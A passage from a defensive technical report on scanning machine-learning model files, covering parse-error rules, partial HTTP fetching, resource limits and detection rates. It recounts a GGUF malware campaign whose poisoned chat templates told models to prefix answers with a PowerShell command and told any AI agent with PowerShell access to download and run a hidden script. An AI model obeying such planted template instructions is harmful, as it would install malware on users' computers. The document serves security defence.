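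This remedy covers only the interpretations the scanner's developers know about. Ten of the 14 types of ZIP ambiguity were unknown until a systematic search by You and colleagues, so even a careful developer could easily have missed some.

### Rules for parse errors

In the cases of the renamed pickle, the bad checksum and the broken pickle, PickleScan returned an error and not a clean result. The error gave users little protection, since a missing badge on Hugging Face can also mean that a scan is unfinished. The following rules would have dealt with all three cases:

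1. **Never report a file as clean after an error.** The result is inconclusive, and the report should identify the part that the scanner could not read.
2. **Keep earlier findings.** If the scanner found a dangerous call before the error, it should report the call as it would in an intact file.
3. **Continue with the rest of the container.** One damaged file should not prevent the scanner from examining the others.
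4. **Try the other possible formats.** A failure may mean only that the scanner chose the wrong parser.
5. **Treat contradictions as errors.** If a file has two different names or sizes in the same archive, the result is inconclusive even if the parser can continue.

The disruption from an inconclusive result depends on how users respond to it. A company that blocks every model with such a result could not use Jina AI's model, for example. Continuing after an error reduces the disruption, because a scanner that reads past the bad checksum can examine the whole model and limit its warning to the checksum, which lets the company make an exception for that one fault.

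About 7% of the popular pickle-based files that Qin and colleagues found had no valid scan result from Hugging Face. Some of those scans may have been unfinished, so the share with real errors could be much smaller.

Rules for handling scanner errors do not help if the scanner finishes normally. PickleScan skipped the unusually named pickle without reporting an error. A package scanner that followed a ZIP archive's index would also have reported no error for the extra files that only uv unpacked.

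### Rejecting non-canonical files

A repository can prevent this second kind of disagreement by refusing files that programs could read in more than one way. These files are called non-canonical because they depart from the one standard layout the repository accepts. The repository can refuse them without knowing which program will open them or which reading is harmful.

PyPI adopted this approach in August 2025, after the discovery of the uv flaw. PyPI's *Preventing ZIP parser confusion attacks on Python package installers* (2025) lists the ZIP archives it now rejects:

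- archives with invalid records
- archives that contain two files with the same name
- archives whose local headers and index list different files
- archives with trailing data or more than one end record
- archives with an incorrect position for the ZIP64 end record

PyPI first checked its 15,000 most downloaded projects to estimate how many the new rules would affect. Of these, 13,468 published wheels, which are Python packages in ZIP format, and all but eight had no problems. Two of the eight contained duplicate file names, which the new ZIP rules forbid, so those rules alone would have affected about one in 6,700 of the projects with wheels. The other six did not match RECORD, a list of contents inside each wheel. PyPI decided to warn maintainers about this mismatch for six months before rejecting new uploads that have it.

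Less popular projects had more problems. Larson reports that rejections rose in the weeks after the rules took effect, but without major disruption to popular packages. uv now applies its own strict checks. Astral reviewed the top 15,000 packages and found three with ZIP errors, none of them malicious. uv still accepts harmless errors like these, and users can turn off its checks if a package they need no longer installs.

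Stricter parsers disagree less. Larson notes that ronomon/zip had the fewest disagreements of the parsers You and colleagues tested. Its developer designed it to reject ambiguous archives, even though this prevents it from opening every valid one.

Strict rules for PyTorch archives might cause model hubs similarly little disruption, because a single function, torch.save, writes most of these files. But PyPI's figures describe packages, so a hub would need to check its own files before setting any rules. A rule against bad checksums would reject Jina AI's model, which people may already depend on. A hub could apply such a rule only to new uploads and ask the owners of older models to save them again.

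The rules would also have to differ between formats. Trailing data is a sensible reason to reject a ZIP archive, and the safetensors loader already rejects files that have any. But PyTorch's older layout stores the tensors' numbers after the last pickle, so a hub that rejected every pickle file with bytes after its final STOP would reject all the ordinary models saved in that layout.

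## How a remote model file is inspected without downloading all of it

HTTP lets a scanner request only the part of a model file that it needs, so it can skip most of the weights. This works better when the format specifies where that part is.

### Range requests

A range request is an ordinary download request with one extra line, such as `Range: bytes=0-7`. Byte positions start at zero and the span includes both ends, so this line selects the first eight bytes. A client can also count from the end of the file, as in `bytes=-100`, which selects the last 100 bytes.

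MDN's *HTTP range requests* lists three possible replies to a request for part of a file. Status 206 means the server is sending the requested part, and 416 means the span lies outside the file. Status 200 means the server is sending the whole file because it doesn't support range requests. The current standard, the IETF's *HTTP Semantics*, makes supporting them optional. A client that asked for eight bytes of a 100-gigabyte model may therefore have to close the connection to avoid receiving all of it.

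A 206 reply includes a Content-Range header, which gives the byte range returned and the file's total size, so the client doesn't need a separate request to get the size. For a file of 4,000,648 bytes, the reply to the request above would contain `bytes 0-7/4000648`.

Hugging Face supports range requests for the files it hosts and uses them to display tensor information on its model pages. Its newer storage system, described in the *Xet documentation*, also accepts them.

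### Safetensors in two requests

Safetensors is the easiest format to read in part, because the first eight bytes give the length of the header. A thread on the Hugging Face forum, *Out-00136.safetensors seems to be corrupted with only 16bytes*, contains about the smallest possible example. The file starts with these eight bytes:

08 00 00 00 00 00 00 00

The file's first eight bytes store the header length, which is 8, with the lowest byte first, so a reader next requests bytes 8 to 15. Those contain `{}` and six spaces, which is an empty JSON header with padding. The file is valid but describes no tensors.

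Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* applies the same method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. If the first eight bytes give a header length of *N*, the second request fetches bytes 8 to 7 + *N*. One entry in the header describes the tensor `h.10.ln_1.weight`, which has 768 four-byte values. Its data starts at position 223,154,176 and ends just before 223,157,248, a span of 768 × 4 = 3,072 bytes. These positions are relative to the start of the tensor data, so the tensor begins at byte 8 + *N* + 223,154,176 of the file.

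The header lists 137,022,720 four-byte values in total, which take up 548,090,880 bytes, so the whole file should be 8 + *N* + 548,090,880 bytes long. An inspector can compare this with the size in the Content-Range line to detect missing or trailing data without downloading any weights.

Reading the header of a typical 2-gigabyte model file requires downloading about 70 kilobytes, or about one part in 30,000, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* for hf-fetch-model, a tool that downloads and inspects Hugging Face models.

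Another tool, hf-mem, estimates how much memory a model needs, usually with one request. It fetches the first 100 kilobytes, because 97% of safetensors headers among the 1,000 most popular models are shorter than that, and makes a second request only for longer headers. In version 0.0.2, the second request stops a few bytes too early, and the code then skips eight bytes that the new reply doesn't contain, so the tool fails on files with these longer headers.

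The sample code in Hugging Face's documentation doesn't check the declared header length before requesting the header. If a malicious file declared a length of many gigabytes, the second request would download the rest of the file. Hugging Face's JavaScript library avoids this by limiting headers to 25 million bytes. The safetensors loader accepts headers of up to 100 million bytes, so it will load some files that the JavaScript library rejects. A scanner that uses this library should report such files as inconclusive.

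Developers often split a large model across several safetensors files and add an index, a JSON file that records which file holds each tensor. The JavaScript library reads up to 10,000,000 bytes of the index, then fetches the header of each file listed in it, up to 20 at a time. A scanner also has to list the repository's contents, because the index may omit some model files.

### GGUF and the growing prefix

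A GGUF file records how many metadata entries it has but not how many bytes they occupy, so a program has to download the first part of the file, parse it, and fetch more if the data runs out before the end of the tensor table.

A GGUF file's metadata can be long because it usually includes the tokeniser's vocabulary. The documentation for *@huggingface/gguf*, Hugging Face's JavaScript parser for remote GGUF files, shows sample output from a Llama 3.1 model with a vocabulary of 128,256 pieces. An 8-byte length precedes each piece, and these lengths alone take up just over a megabyte.

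llama.cpp has a function for reading remote GGUF metadata, adapted from the Hugging Face parser. As Debian's *gguf-model-data.cpp*, a packaged copy of the source code, shows, it first requests 2 megabytes. If parsing fails, it doubles the amount and tries again, giving up if 64 megabytes is not enough. It starts from byte 0 each time, so a file that needs all six attempts costs 126 megabytes of downloads. Requesting only the next span and adding it to the bytes already received would cost 64.

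The function has two other weaknesses that a security tool should not copy:

- It treats every parsing failure as a sign that it needs more data. If a large file doesn't start with the letters GGUF, the function still makes all six requests and then reports that the metadata is too long. 
- It accepts a status 200 reply and stores whatever arrives. If the server ignored the range, the function would download the entire model into memory before parsing the first byte.

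The function is meant to list a model's tensors and their dimensions, and it skips the chat template. A scanner could use the same reading pattern but would have to keep the template. The scanner could also check the declared tensor sizes against the total file size in the Content-Range header.

### ZIP archives from the end

In Stevens (2025), in *Partial ZIP File Downloads*, the example is an archive of 13,189,336 bytes, but the same method works for one of many gigabytes. The client asks the server for the file's size, fetches the index near the end, and then requests only the member it wants. For a PyTorch archive, the steps are as follows:

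1. Request the last 65,557 bytes. The end record is 22 bytes long and a comment of up to 65,535 bytes may follow it, so this span always contains the record.
2. Read the index's position and length from the end record, and request any part of the index that has not already arrived. An archive larger than about 4 gigabytes has a ZIP64 end record to read first.
3. Find data.pkl in the index, along with the position of its local header.
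4. Request the local header and the data after it, then parse the pickle.

Since torch.save doesn't compress its archives by default, the scanner can read the pickle's opcodes directly from the last reply. It doesn't have to download the numbered files that hold the weights. If an archive is compressed, the scanner also has to limit how much it unpacks, because a small compressed file can expand enormously.

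An example in the documentation for seekablehttpfile, a Python library that makes a remote file behave like a local one, reads the index of a 284-megabyte TensorFlow package and lists its 9,414 files using four requests and about 1.3 megabytes of data. The library works with Python's standard zipfile module, which requests only the data it needs. *Lazy ZIP over HTTP*, a module in the pip installer, takes the cruder approach of downloading chunks backwards from the end of the archive until zipfile can open the result.

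Choosing which members to read is harder than reading them. A scanner that fetched only files ending in .pkl would miss a pickle with an unusual extension, as PickleScan did. Checking the first few bytes of every member would catch it, but this can take one request per member, and a large model may have hundreds of members. A scanner with a limited number of requests can start with data.pkl and everything outside the data folder, then sample the rest and record which members it did not open.

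The same method works for Keras's .keras format, which stores config.json and the weights as separate archive members, and for NumPy's .npz archives, where each array starts with a short header. The anamnesis library, which inspects and converts models, can read headers in safetensors, GGUF, .npz and PyTorch files through range requests. For PyTorch files, it interprets about 36 of pickle's 68 opcodes and applies an allowlist.

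### Formats that suit partial reading less well

A bare pickle has no index. Its opcodes come one after another, mixed with the data they use, and a function call can appear anywhere before the final STOP. A scanner can skip a long byte string, because its length is stored before it, and request the bytes that follow. But the scanner has to parse everything up to that string first, and it cannot know in advance how many such strings there are. If joblib has compressed the pickle, the scanner cannot skip any data, because it has to decompress the pickle from the beginning.

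PyTorch's older file layout is an exception. It also lacks an index, but its pickles come before the raw numbers, so a scanner can fetch a growing prefix as it would for GGUF. The scanner should continue past the first STOP opcode until it has read the pickled list of storages.

HDF5 stores the addresses of its objects inside other objects, which can be anywhere in the file, so the scanner has to read each reply before it can send the next request. For a Keras .h5 file, it may find the model's configuration after a few requests. Checking for references to other files takes longer because the scanner has to visit every dataset.

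Protobuf files also lack an index, although each text or nested field is preceded by its length. A scanner can use that length to skip a large tensor in an ONNX file, but the graph may contain hundreds of tensors, each requiring another skip. Fields can appear in any order, so the scanner has to reach the end of the file to be sure of finding them all. Downloading the whole file is often simpler, since ONNX limits the main file to 2 gigabytes. A SavedModel's saved_model.pb is usually small too, because the weights are stored in separate files.

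### A capped-fetch procedure

A scanner that reads files from strangers has to allow for false lengths, servers that ignore ranges, and files that change between requests. The following procedure works for any of these formats:

1. Ask the hub which commit the chosen branch currently points to. Use that commit's identifier in the address of every later request.
2. Request the single byte `0-0`. Record the file's size from the Content-Range line and its ETag, an identifier that the server changes when the file changes.
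3. Set a fetch cap for the file, along with limits on time and the number of requests.
4. Before each further request, check that the span lies inside the file and fits within the remaining cap. If a length declared in the file fails this check, record the problem and do not send the request.
5. Send the request and ask the server not to compress its reply. Accept only status 206 with the expected span, total size and ETag. For any other reply, close the connection without reading the body.
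6. Count the bytes as they arrive. If the server sends more than the requested amount, close the connection. If it sends less, treat the request as failed.
7. Pass the bytes to the parser, which should report that it has finished, that it needs a particular span, or that the file is malformed. If it needs more, return to step 4.
8. At the cap, stop fetching, keep any findings, and mark the unread part as inconclusive.
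9. Record the commit, file name, size and ETag, every span received, and the reason that fetching stopped.

Step 1 matters because a branch name such as "main" can point to different files at different times. If a developer uploads a new version between two requests, the scanner may combine the header length from the old file with the header from the new one. An attacker could switch the files deliberately, and a similar gap between two requests caused a vulnerability in Hugging Face's Diffusers library. The user also has to download the same commit that the scanner examined, because a later version of "main" may differ.

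Existing tools handle this differently. llama.cpp's function and the sample code in Hugging Face's documentation both read from "main". Hugging Face's JavaScript library and hf-mem let the user specify a revision, but hf-mem defaults to "main". hf-fetch-model's documentation advises users who write scripts to pass the commit identifier, which the tool prints when it lists a repository's files. The tool gets that identifier with the one-byte request in step 2. Hugging Face's first reply contains the commit and the ETag and redirects the tool to a storage server, whose reply gives the file's size.

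*HTTP Range Requests* on http.dev explains that a client can check whether a file has changed by adding an If-Range header containing the file's ETag. If the file has changed, the server ignores the range and sends the whole new file. That helps someone resuming a download, but a scanner would have to close the connection to avoid downloading it. The If-Match header suits a scanner better because it makes the server return an error if the file has changed.

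Tools also differ in how they handle a server that ignores the range for other reasons. hf-mem accepts only status 206 and reports anything else as an error. cached-path's *Source code for cached_path.bytes_range* warns that its function may download the entire file if the server doesn't support ranges. That fallback is reasonable for a program that needs the data however large the download, but it would defeat a fetch cap.

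The check in step 4 protects the scanner's memory as well as its bandwidth. A parser that allocates memory according to a declared size can run out, and faulty arithmetic on such sizes can be worse. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) describes an overflow, since fixed, in llama.cpp's main GGUF parser that allowed a file to trigger reads or writes outside the allocated memory.

### The Splunk survey of GGUF templates

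The software company Splunk examined chat templates across Hugging Face by reading only part of each model file. Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time* examines whether anyone was using the templates to add hidden instructions, as Pillar Security had shown was possible. In January 2026, Hugging Face listed 156,838 GGUF models, with about 219,000 files from more than 2,500 accounts.

Hodgkinson first wrote the scanner in Python, but it was unreliable when handling many downloads at once and took up to two minutes per repository. A new version in Rust, which is better suited to parallel work, cut that to about ten seconds. Scanning the repositories one at a time would then take about 18 days instead of up to 218. Hodgkinson attributes the speed-up to the rewrite. At the same time, the scanner began to request roughly the first 20 megabytes of each file instead of downloading it whole, and to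 slow down automatically when Hugging Face limited its requests.

Downloading 20 megabytes from each of 219,000 files would total about 4.4 terabytes and take just under ten hours at a steady gigabit per second, compared with months for the full files.

The scanner extracted every metadata entry whose name began with `tokenizer.chat_template`. Nearly all the models had at least one. Removing duplicates reduced the data to about 1,200 distinct records, and further comparison left roughly 50 unique templates, few enough for a person to read. Deduplication works well because most uploaders copy a template from the original model or its documentation. If an attacker adds an instruction to a copied template, the altered version stands out from the thousands of identical ones.

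Hodgkinson describes 24 distinct main chat templates, mostly variations on existing ones, and five distinct templates for using tools, all of which matched models trained with a published format called Hermes-3. A few models from a group that converts many models to GGUF also had a template for the start of the reply. None of the templates looked malicious.

Hodgkinson also compared the template inside each file with the one shown in the repository's metadata, since a hidden difference would be suspicious. The differences were in style or structure, or came from uploaders adapting a model to a different program. Hodgkinson concluded that template poisoning was plausible but "currently unexploited", and recommended repeating the analysis regularly.

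That advice proved sound when Düzgün found malicious templates on Hugging Face ten months later. The survey covered only templates that were public in January and fell within the first 20 megabytes of a file. Its method would still be a practical way to find new malicious templates, because after the first survey a reviewer would have to read only the templates that had not appeared before.

### Tools that download whole files

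Most tools that read only part of a remote model file are designed to list tensors or estimate memory needs, not to scan for security threats, so they extract the fields required for those tasks and ignore the rest.

| Tool | Purpose | What it fetches from a remote model file |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's JavaScript parser | Listing tensors | The safetensors header, up to 25,000,000 bytes |
| hf-fetch-model's inspect command | Listing and comparing tensors | The safetensors header |
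| hf-mem | Estimating memory needs | The first 100 kilobytes of a safetensors file |
| llama.cpp's metadata function | Listing tensors and dimensions | A GGUF prefix of 2 to 64 megabytes |
| Splunk's scanner | Reviewing chat templates | Roughly the first 20 megabytes of a GGUF file |
| ModelAudit | Detecting payloads | Apparently the whole file, up to a size limit |

ModelAudit accepts the address of a model on Hugging Face, in cloud storage or in a company's model registry. Promptfoo's *Advanced Usage* describes this as scanning without manual downloading, meaning that the tool fetches the files for the user. The guide lists options to limit file size and scanning time, but none to read only part of a file. If a file exceeds the size limit, ModelAudit warns that it is too large to scan, and the guide suggests raising the limit.

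Some methods need the whole file. Ali and Case had to download complete models because they loaded and ran them. ModelAudit's search for programs and scripts in raw weights also has to read every byte it covers. Hugging Face has less reason to save bandwidth because the files it scans are already on its own platform.

A full download also lets the user verify the file's SHA-256 hash, which depends on every byte. hf-fetch-model compares this hash with the one Hugging Face reports and warns the user if they differ. A scanner that has read only 70 kilobytes of a 2-gigabyte file cannot calculate the hash, so it has to rely on the hub to return bytes from the commit it requested.

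## What size limits protect and what they leave unread

A fetch cap saves bandwidth. An inspector also needs limits because it parses untrusted files, and a malicious one can use up the machine's memory, disk space or time. But any limit leaves part of some files unread, and an attacker can put a payload there.

### Small files that use large resources

A decompression bomb is a small compressed file that expands to a very large size. Compression programs store repeated data as a short description, so a long run of zeros takes up very little space. Deflate, the usual compression method in ZIP archives, can shrink such data about a thousandfold, so a 20-megabyte download could expand to about 20 gigabytes.

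ModelAudit treats a ZIP archive as suspicious if its contents expand more than 100 times, according to Promptfoo. This ratio is useful but not enough by itself. A harmless array of zeros can exceed it, and an archive nested inside another can turn one megabyte into 10 gigabytes without exceeding it at either level. The inspector should count bytes as the decompressor produces them, add up the counts from every level, and stop at a fixed total. It can't rely on the uncompressed size recorded in the archive, because an attacker can write any number there.

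A file can also exhaust a parser without using compression. *GGUF Python Reader*, a vulnerability report posted on Hugging Face, describes a 44-byte GGUF file whose header declares 100 million metadata entries. llama.cpp's Python library for reading GGUF files accepted this number and hung while trying to read that many entries.

Multiplying the claimed number of entries by the minimum entry size would have shown that the count was false. Even an entry with an empty name needs 8 bytes for the name's length, 4 for the type code and at least 1 for the value. At 13 bytes each, 100 million entries would take up 1.3 billion bytes, but this file has only 20 bytes after its 24-byte fixed header.

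Openwall's *Security Advisory* (2026), which came from an automated audit by Nous Research's Hermes Agent, describes a similar gap in the same Python library. A tensor could declare more than 4 billion dimensions, and the library would try to read about 32 gigabytes of dimension sizes. llama.cpp's C++ parser allows at most four dimensions.

The C++ parser also limits each piece of text to 1 gibibyte (1,073,741,824 bytes) and each list to the same number of elements. The advisory recommends much lower limits, 64 megabytes and 128 million elements, and warns that a list of long texts could in theory require an exabyte of memory. The actual danger is smaller because the parser also compares each declared length with the number of bytes left in the file. This check stops a tiny file from declaring a gigabyte of text, but a file of several gigabytes can still pass it, so a lower limit would still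 help.

Tighter limits can still allow ordinary models. *gguf.rs*, the source code of a GGUF reader written in Rust, limits strings to a million bytes and arrays to a million elements. The Llama 3.1 vocabulary, with 128,256 tokens, would fit easily within the array limit.

### A separate limit for each resource

A file can stay within one limit and still exhaust a different resource, so an inspector needs at least five:

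- **Bytes fetched.** This limit protects bandwidth and storage, but a decompression bomb can be small enough to pass it.
- **Bytes after decompression.** This stops the bomb. The 44-byte GGUF file passes because it contains no compressed data.
- **Declared counts and lengths.** The parser should check these before it starts a loop or sets memory aside.
- **Depth.** GGUF lists can be nested, as archives can. A parser that calls itself at each level may crash if the nesting is deep enough.
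- **Time.** Some files are slow to parse even though every number in them is plausible. If a parser compares each new name with all the earlier ones, a million names require about 500 billion comparisons, yet a million short entries could fit in less than 20 megabytes.

A memory limit on the whole process is a useful backstop, since a library may use more memory than the scanner's developers expected. It works best if the parser runs in its own process, so that the operating system can stop the parser without losing the rest of the scan.

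### Default limits and what tools report

ClamAV, the antivirus program that Hugging Face runs on uploads, has limits on size, depth, number of files and time. The table compares its default limits, taken from its settings manual, *clamd.conf(5)*, with those of two loaders and ModelAudit.

| Tool | Default limits | Result when a file exceeds a limit |
|---|---|---|
| safetensors loader | 100 million bytes for the header | It refuses the file |
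| llama.cpp's C++ GGUF parser | 1 gibibyte per piece of text, about 1.07 billion elements per list, 4 dimensions per tensor | It refuses the file |
| ModelAudit | 512 mebibytes (536,870,912 bytes) for a scanner that reads a whole file, unless that scanner sets its own limit | It reports an incomplete scan |
| ClamAV | 100 megabytes per file, 400 megabytes per scan, 17 levels of nesting, 10,000 files per container, 2 minutes | It raises no alert about size or depth unless an administrator turns that alert on |

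A loader that reaches a limit refuses the file, but the user can still open a file after a scanner reaches its limit, so the scanner's report matters more.

ClamAV's default report is the least helpful of these because it does not show when ClamAV has skipped a large file. At two bytes per parameter, the 100-megabyte limit allows a model of 50 million parameters, less than a tenth the size of the smallest model among the fifteen notable releases from summer 2026. An administrator can raise the limit, but ClamAV's design prevents it from scanning files larger than 2 gigabytes.

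An archive smaller than the limit per scan can still exceed it, because ClamAV counts the archive and then counts the files inside it again. A PyTorch archive is normally uncompressed, so one of 250 megabytes counts as about 500 megabytes. It would exceed the default limit of 400 megabytes per scan even if an administrator had raised the limit per file.

Sources differ on which files Hugging Face scans with ClamAV. Hugging Face's malware page describes a scan of every file and mentions no size limit. But *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), an article from the German AI site KIberblick, cites Hugging Face documentation as saying that the scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes. This limit is plausible because ClamAV itself has the same one. Many model files are larger than 2 gigabytes.

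With the alert turned on, ClamAV flags an oversized file under a name that begins "Heuristics.Limits.Exceeded". According to *asset-manager*, a guide for developers of the British government's website, the site's upload system treats such a file as infected, and the developers usually have to raise a limit. This is a cautious policy for documents, but a model hub that adopted it would label most large language models as infected.

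### How much a 20-megabyte prefix covers

Suppose an inspector reads the first 20 megabytes of a 5-gigabyte model file. The share it covers is

20,000,000 / 5,000,000,000 = 0.004, or 0.4%.

The other 4.98 gigabytes remain unread. For a GGUF file, the part that was read will normally include all the metadata and the tensor table, which is why Hodgkinson could survey chat templates this way. A prefix of the same length might contain none of the important parts of a ZIP archive, because the index is at the end of the file.

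The percentage is therefore a poor guide to how thorough a scan was. Raising the cap to 100 megabytes would increase coverage to 2%, but the extra 80 megabytes would usually be weights. A report is more useful if it lists which parts of the file the inspector read in full, which it only measured, and which it did not examine. For a GGUF file, the list would include any data after the last tensor, where attackers hid a program in November 2026.

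### The Mir2k campaign

Düzgün, the researcher known as Root0ne, scanned Hugging Face's 3.27 million public model repositories on 26 November 2026 as part of a project called Malspark. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the scan parsed 572,184 chat templates without running them. It found five malicious repositories, all with GGUF files, from two accounts, Mir2k and timdedid. That is about one in every 45,000 repositories with GGUF files.

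On 22 November, the attacker used a new account, Mir2k, to create fourteen repositories. Twelve were empty and named after models that people expected to appear soon. The other two offered "uncensored" language models, which their makers advertise as having fewer restrictions on their answers. The attacker uploaded those models' files on 22 and 24 November.

Each model file had a Windows program attached after its last tensor, where loaders ignore it, so the models worked normally. The program, called ollie, gives an attacker remote control of the computer. It also steals passwords saved in browsers, targets cryptocurrency wallets and can record keystrokes and webcam images. It is 11.47 megabytes, and Faisal reports that 10.25 of those are a copy of Tor, software for anonymous connections.

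Some scanners check for attached programs by reading the last few kilobytes of a file. This failed for both models. In the first, about half a megabyte of filler followed the program, so these scanners read only filler. Reading the last 65,557 bytes, which is enough to locate a ZIP archive's end record, would have had the same result. In the second, the attacker had compressed the program using Deflate without a header, so a scanner looking for the signature of a Windows program would not have found one even if it had read the whole file.

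ClamAV can look for Windows programs embedded in other files, but by default only in files up to 40 megabytes. In Düzgün's tests, neither antivirus programs nor pickle scanners flagged the live files.

The program could not start by itself. Both models had harmless chat templates until 26 November, when the attacker replaced them with templates containing an instruction to begin every answer with a command for PowerShell, Windows's command-line tool. If a user copied and ran the command, it extracted ollie from the model file and started it. About nine hours later, the attacker changed the templates again so that the command would search the user's whole profile for the model file instead of looking in one fixed place.

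Because of the delay, inspecting only the templates on 25 November would have found nothing, although both files already contained the program. People who downloaded the models before the change have the program but not the instruction that leads to its use. Düzgün found no earlier public report of an attack that combined an attached program with a template changed days later.

### The timdedid models and the download figures

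The timdedid account published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model on 21 and 22 November. The copies contained no attached program, but when the user's latest message included "What is", their template added an instruction for any AI agent with PowerShell access to download a script and run it in a hidden window. Düzgün could not obtain the script, so its purpose is unknown.

A check for trailing data would not detect these models, but a prefix scan can find their templates in the metadata at the start of the file. The scanner therefore needs a different check for each campaign, but it does not have to download the weights for either.

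By 27 November, users had downloaded the two Mir2k models 1,488 and 458 times and the timdedid models 482 times. The total of 2,428 rose to 2,807 before Hugging Face disabled the repositories. The number of infected computers is unknown and could be much smaller than the number of downloads. A Mir2k user had to run the command, and a timdedid user needed an agent that would obey the instruction and had permission to act on it. Düzgün's headline refers to more than 2,400 victims, but KIberblick points out that Düzgün distinguishes downloads from people in the same article.

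Removing the files from Hugging Face did not remove every copy. On 29 November, KIberblick found one of the timdedid models still available from Ollama's model library, where it had 173 downloads. KIberblick confirmed the match without downloading the model, by comparing the SHA-256 hash in Ollama's description of the file with the one Düzgün had published.

### Measuring trailing data without reading it

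An inspector can detect data after the last tensor from the tensor table and the file's total size. If *F* is the file's size and *S* is the position where the tensor data starts, then

end of the model = *S* + the largest value of (tensor's starting position + tensor's size)

trailing data = *F* − end of the model.

For example, suppose a GGUF file's tensor table ends 3,999,987 bytes into the file. With the usual alignment of 32 bytes, padding moves the start of the tensor data to the next multiple of 32, so *S* is 4,000,000. The farthest tensor starts 4,960,000,000 bytes after that and takes up 33,554,432 bytes.

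| Quantity | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Start of the tensor data | 4,000,000 |
| Farthest tensor's starting position | + 4,960,000,000 |
| Farthest tensor's size | + 33,554,432 |
| End of the model | = 4,997,554,432 |
| File size reported by the server | 5,009,524,432 |
| Trailing data | 11,970,000 |

The inspector has found almost 12 megabytes of trailing data after reading only about 4 megabytes from the start of the file. Mir2k's first model had roughly the same amount of trailing data, made up of the 11.47-megabyte program and half a megabyte of filler. The calculation depends only on lengths, so compressing the program does not hide it. The same calculation would have exposed both Mir2k files on the day they were uploaded, before the attacker changed the templates.

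A few trailing bytes are normal, because programs that write GGUF files often pad the last tensor to the next multiple of the alignment, which adds at most 31 bytes. Any more than that deserves a closer look, though the calculation cannot show what the extra bytes are. The inspector can request only those bytes, here 4,997,554,432 to 5,009,524,431. Those bytes and the start of the file total about 16 megabytes, which is under a 20-megabyte cap.

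A negative result means that the tensor table describes more data than the file contains. The file may be an incomplete upload or an attack like the one on Ollama, where a false tensor size made the program read other data from memory. In both cases the inspector should report the mismatch.

The alignment needs a separate check because it comes from the file's metadata. Openwall's advisory points out that llama.cpp requires it to be a power of two but sets no maximum. A small file could declare an alignment of 2,147,483,648 bytes, which would place the start of the tensor data far beyond the end of the file. The inspector should reject such a value before using it in the calculation.

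Düzgün has released gguf-radar, an open-source tool that checks for trailing data and suspicious templates and can write a clean copy of the file with the same weights. *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, an article by 黃 on the Hong Kong news site HK01, reports that the tool can examine the beginning and end of a remote file without downloading the rest. KIberblick had not tested the tool and, because it was only two days old, advises reading its code and running it in isolation.

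The subtraction cannot reveal anything hidden inside the tensors. Düzgün cites EvilModel, a 2021 study that stored malware in the least significant bits of a model's weights, which leaves the file's length and tensor table unchanged.

### Why a limit must give an inconclusive result

When a scanner reaches a limit on a file, the accurate result is inconclusive, as it is after a parse error. Reporting every such file as clean would let an attacker get a payload past the scanner by making the file larger, and reporting every one as malicious would flag most large models.

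The pull request *fix* (mldangelo-oai, 2026), a proposed change to a project's code, describes how ModelAudit followed this rule with a 2.24-gigabyte Keras file. The result was of little practical use. The file holds the weights of XLM-RoBERTa-large, a public language model, in HDF5 format. It is about four times ModelAudit's 512-mebibyte limit for reading a whole file, so ModelAudit stopped before examining any of it. ModelAudit recorded that the file exceeded the limit and returned exit code 2, which means that the scan did not succeed.

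Raising the limit would have let the scan continue, but the scanner would have read more than 2 gigabytes into memory. The developers instead changed the Keras scanner to go through the HDF5 file's structure and read only the configuration, names and links it needed. ModelAudit then scanned the same file in 0.87 seconds, using about 97 megabytes of memory, and reported no problems. It no longer calculates a hash for such large HDF5 files, because that would mean reading every byte.

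The first versions of the change were less safe than the limit they replaced. Reviewers made a test file just over the old limit that drew data from another file on the computer, the kind of reference behind the Keras vulnerability CVE-2026-1669. The new version of ModelAudit missed the reference and returned exit code 0, which means it found no security problems. After the developers fixed this, reviewers in a second round put references in two other places that Keras reads, the model's top-level variables and the optimiser's saved state (data for resuming training). ModelAudit again reported both files as clean. The old version would have reported all these files as incomplete scans.

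The second review also found a limit that took effect too late. The scanner was supposed to reject lists of layer names longer than 4,096 items or 10 mebibytes, but the library it used to open the file allocated memory for the list before the scanner could check its length. A list of four million names raised memory use to 331 megabytes, and a longer one could have crashed the scanner. The reviewers suggested keeping a cautious size limit or running the parser in a separate process with a fixed memory allowance.

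The developers merged the change on 12 June 2026. The final version detects the references that earlier versions missed, and its tests include all the locations the reviewers had used. If a list or configuration is too large to examine, the result is inconclusive.

An inconclusive result protects users only if the next program acts on it. *ModelAudit* lists three exit codes: 0 if the scan found no security problems, 1 if it found some, and 2 for scan errors. An automated system that blocks only code 1 would have accepted the Keras file even though ModelAudit had read none of it. ModelAudit also returns code 1 when a scan finds a security problem but is otherwise inconclusive, so a reviewer who decides that the finding is harmless still needs to check the detailed output for parts of the file that the scanner did not read.

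## How scanners judge a parsed file and how often they are right

After a scanner has read the right bytes and parsed them correctly, it still has to decide whether the contents are dangerous. For a pickle, the evidence is the functions the file looks up, the arguments it supplies and the order of the steps. Scanners judge this evidence with a denylist, an allowlist, a trace of how the file uses each function, or a classifier trained on examples.

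A scanner's detection rate is the share of malicious files it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless files it flags. Qin and colleagues measured both for three scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious pickle-based files. They counted only the files each scanner could process, which can make a scanner look better than it is. They report that ModelScan missed 8.4% of the malicious files, which works out to 7 of 83. It could not process the other nine, so it flagged 76 of the 92, or 83%.

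### Denylists

PickleScan and ModelScan check each function that a file looks up against a list of dangerous ones, such as those that run operating-system commands. ModelScan accepts anything that is not on its list. PickleScan also has a list of safe functions and marks anything on neither list as suspicious.

Denylists work well against attackers who use well-known functions. *Models Are Codes* (2024) describes MalHug, a detection system that ran at the Chinese technology company Ant Group and covered more than 705,000 models and 176,000 datasets. MalHug found 91 malicious models and 9 malicious scripts for loading datasets. Some payloads opened reverse shells, and others stole login details or collected information about the victim's computer. Pradhan and colleagues later scanned 85 samples from this search, and PickleScan and ModelScan each caught 84. Most of the samples used exec, a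 Python function that runs text as code and is on most denylists.

A denylist fails when a file uses a dangerous function that isn't on it. Such functions are common because ordinary library functions often pass their input to a more dangerous one. For example, a profiler has to run a piece of code to measure how long it takes. According to Chhabria, PickleScan's denylist blocked one way of calling Python's profiler but not another with nearly the same name.

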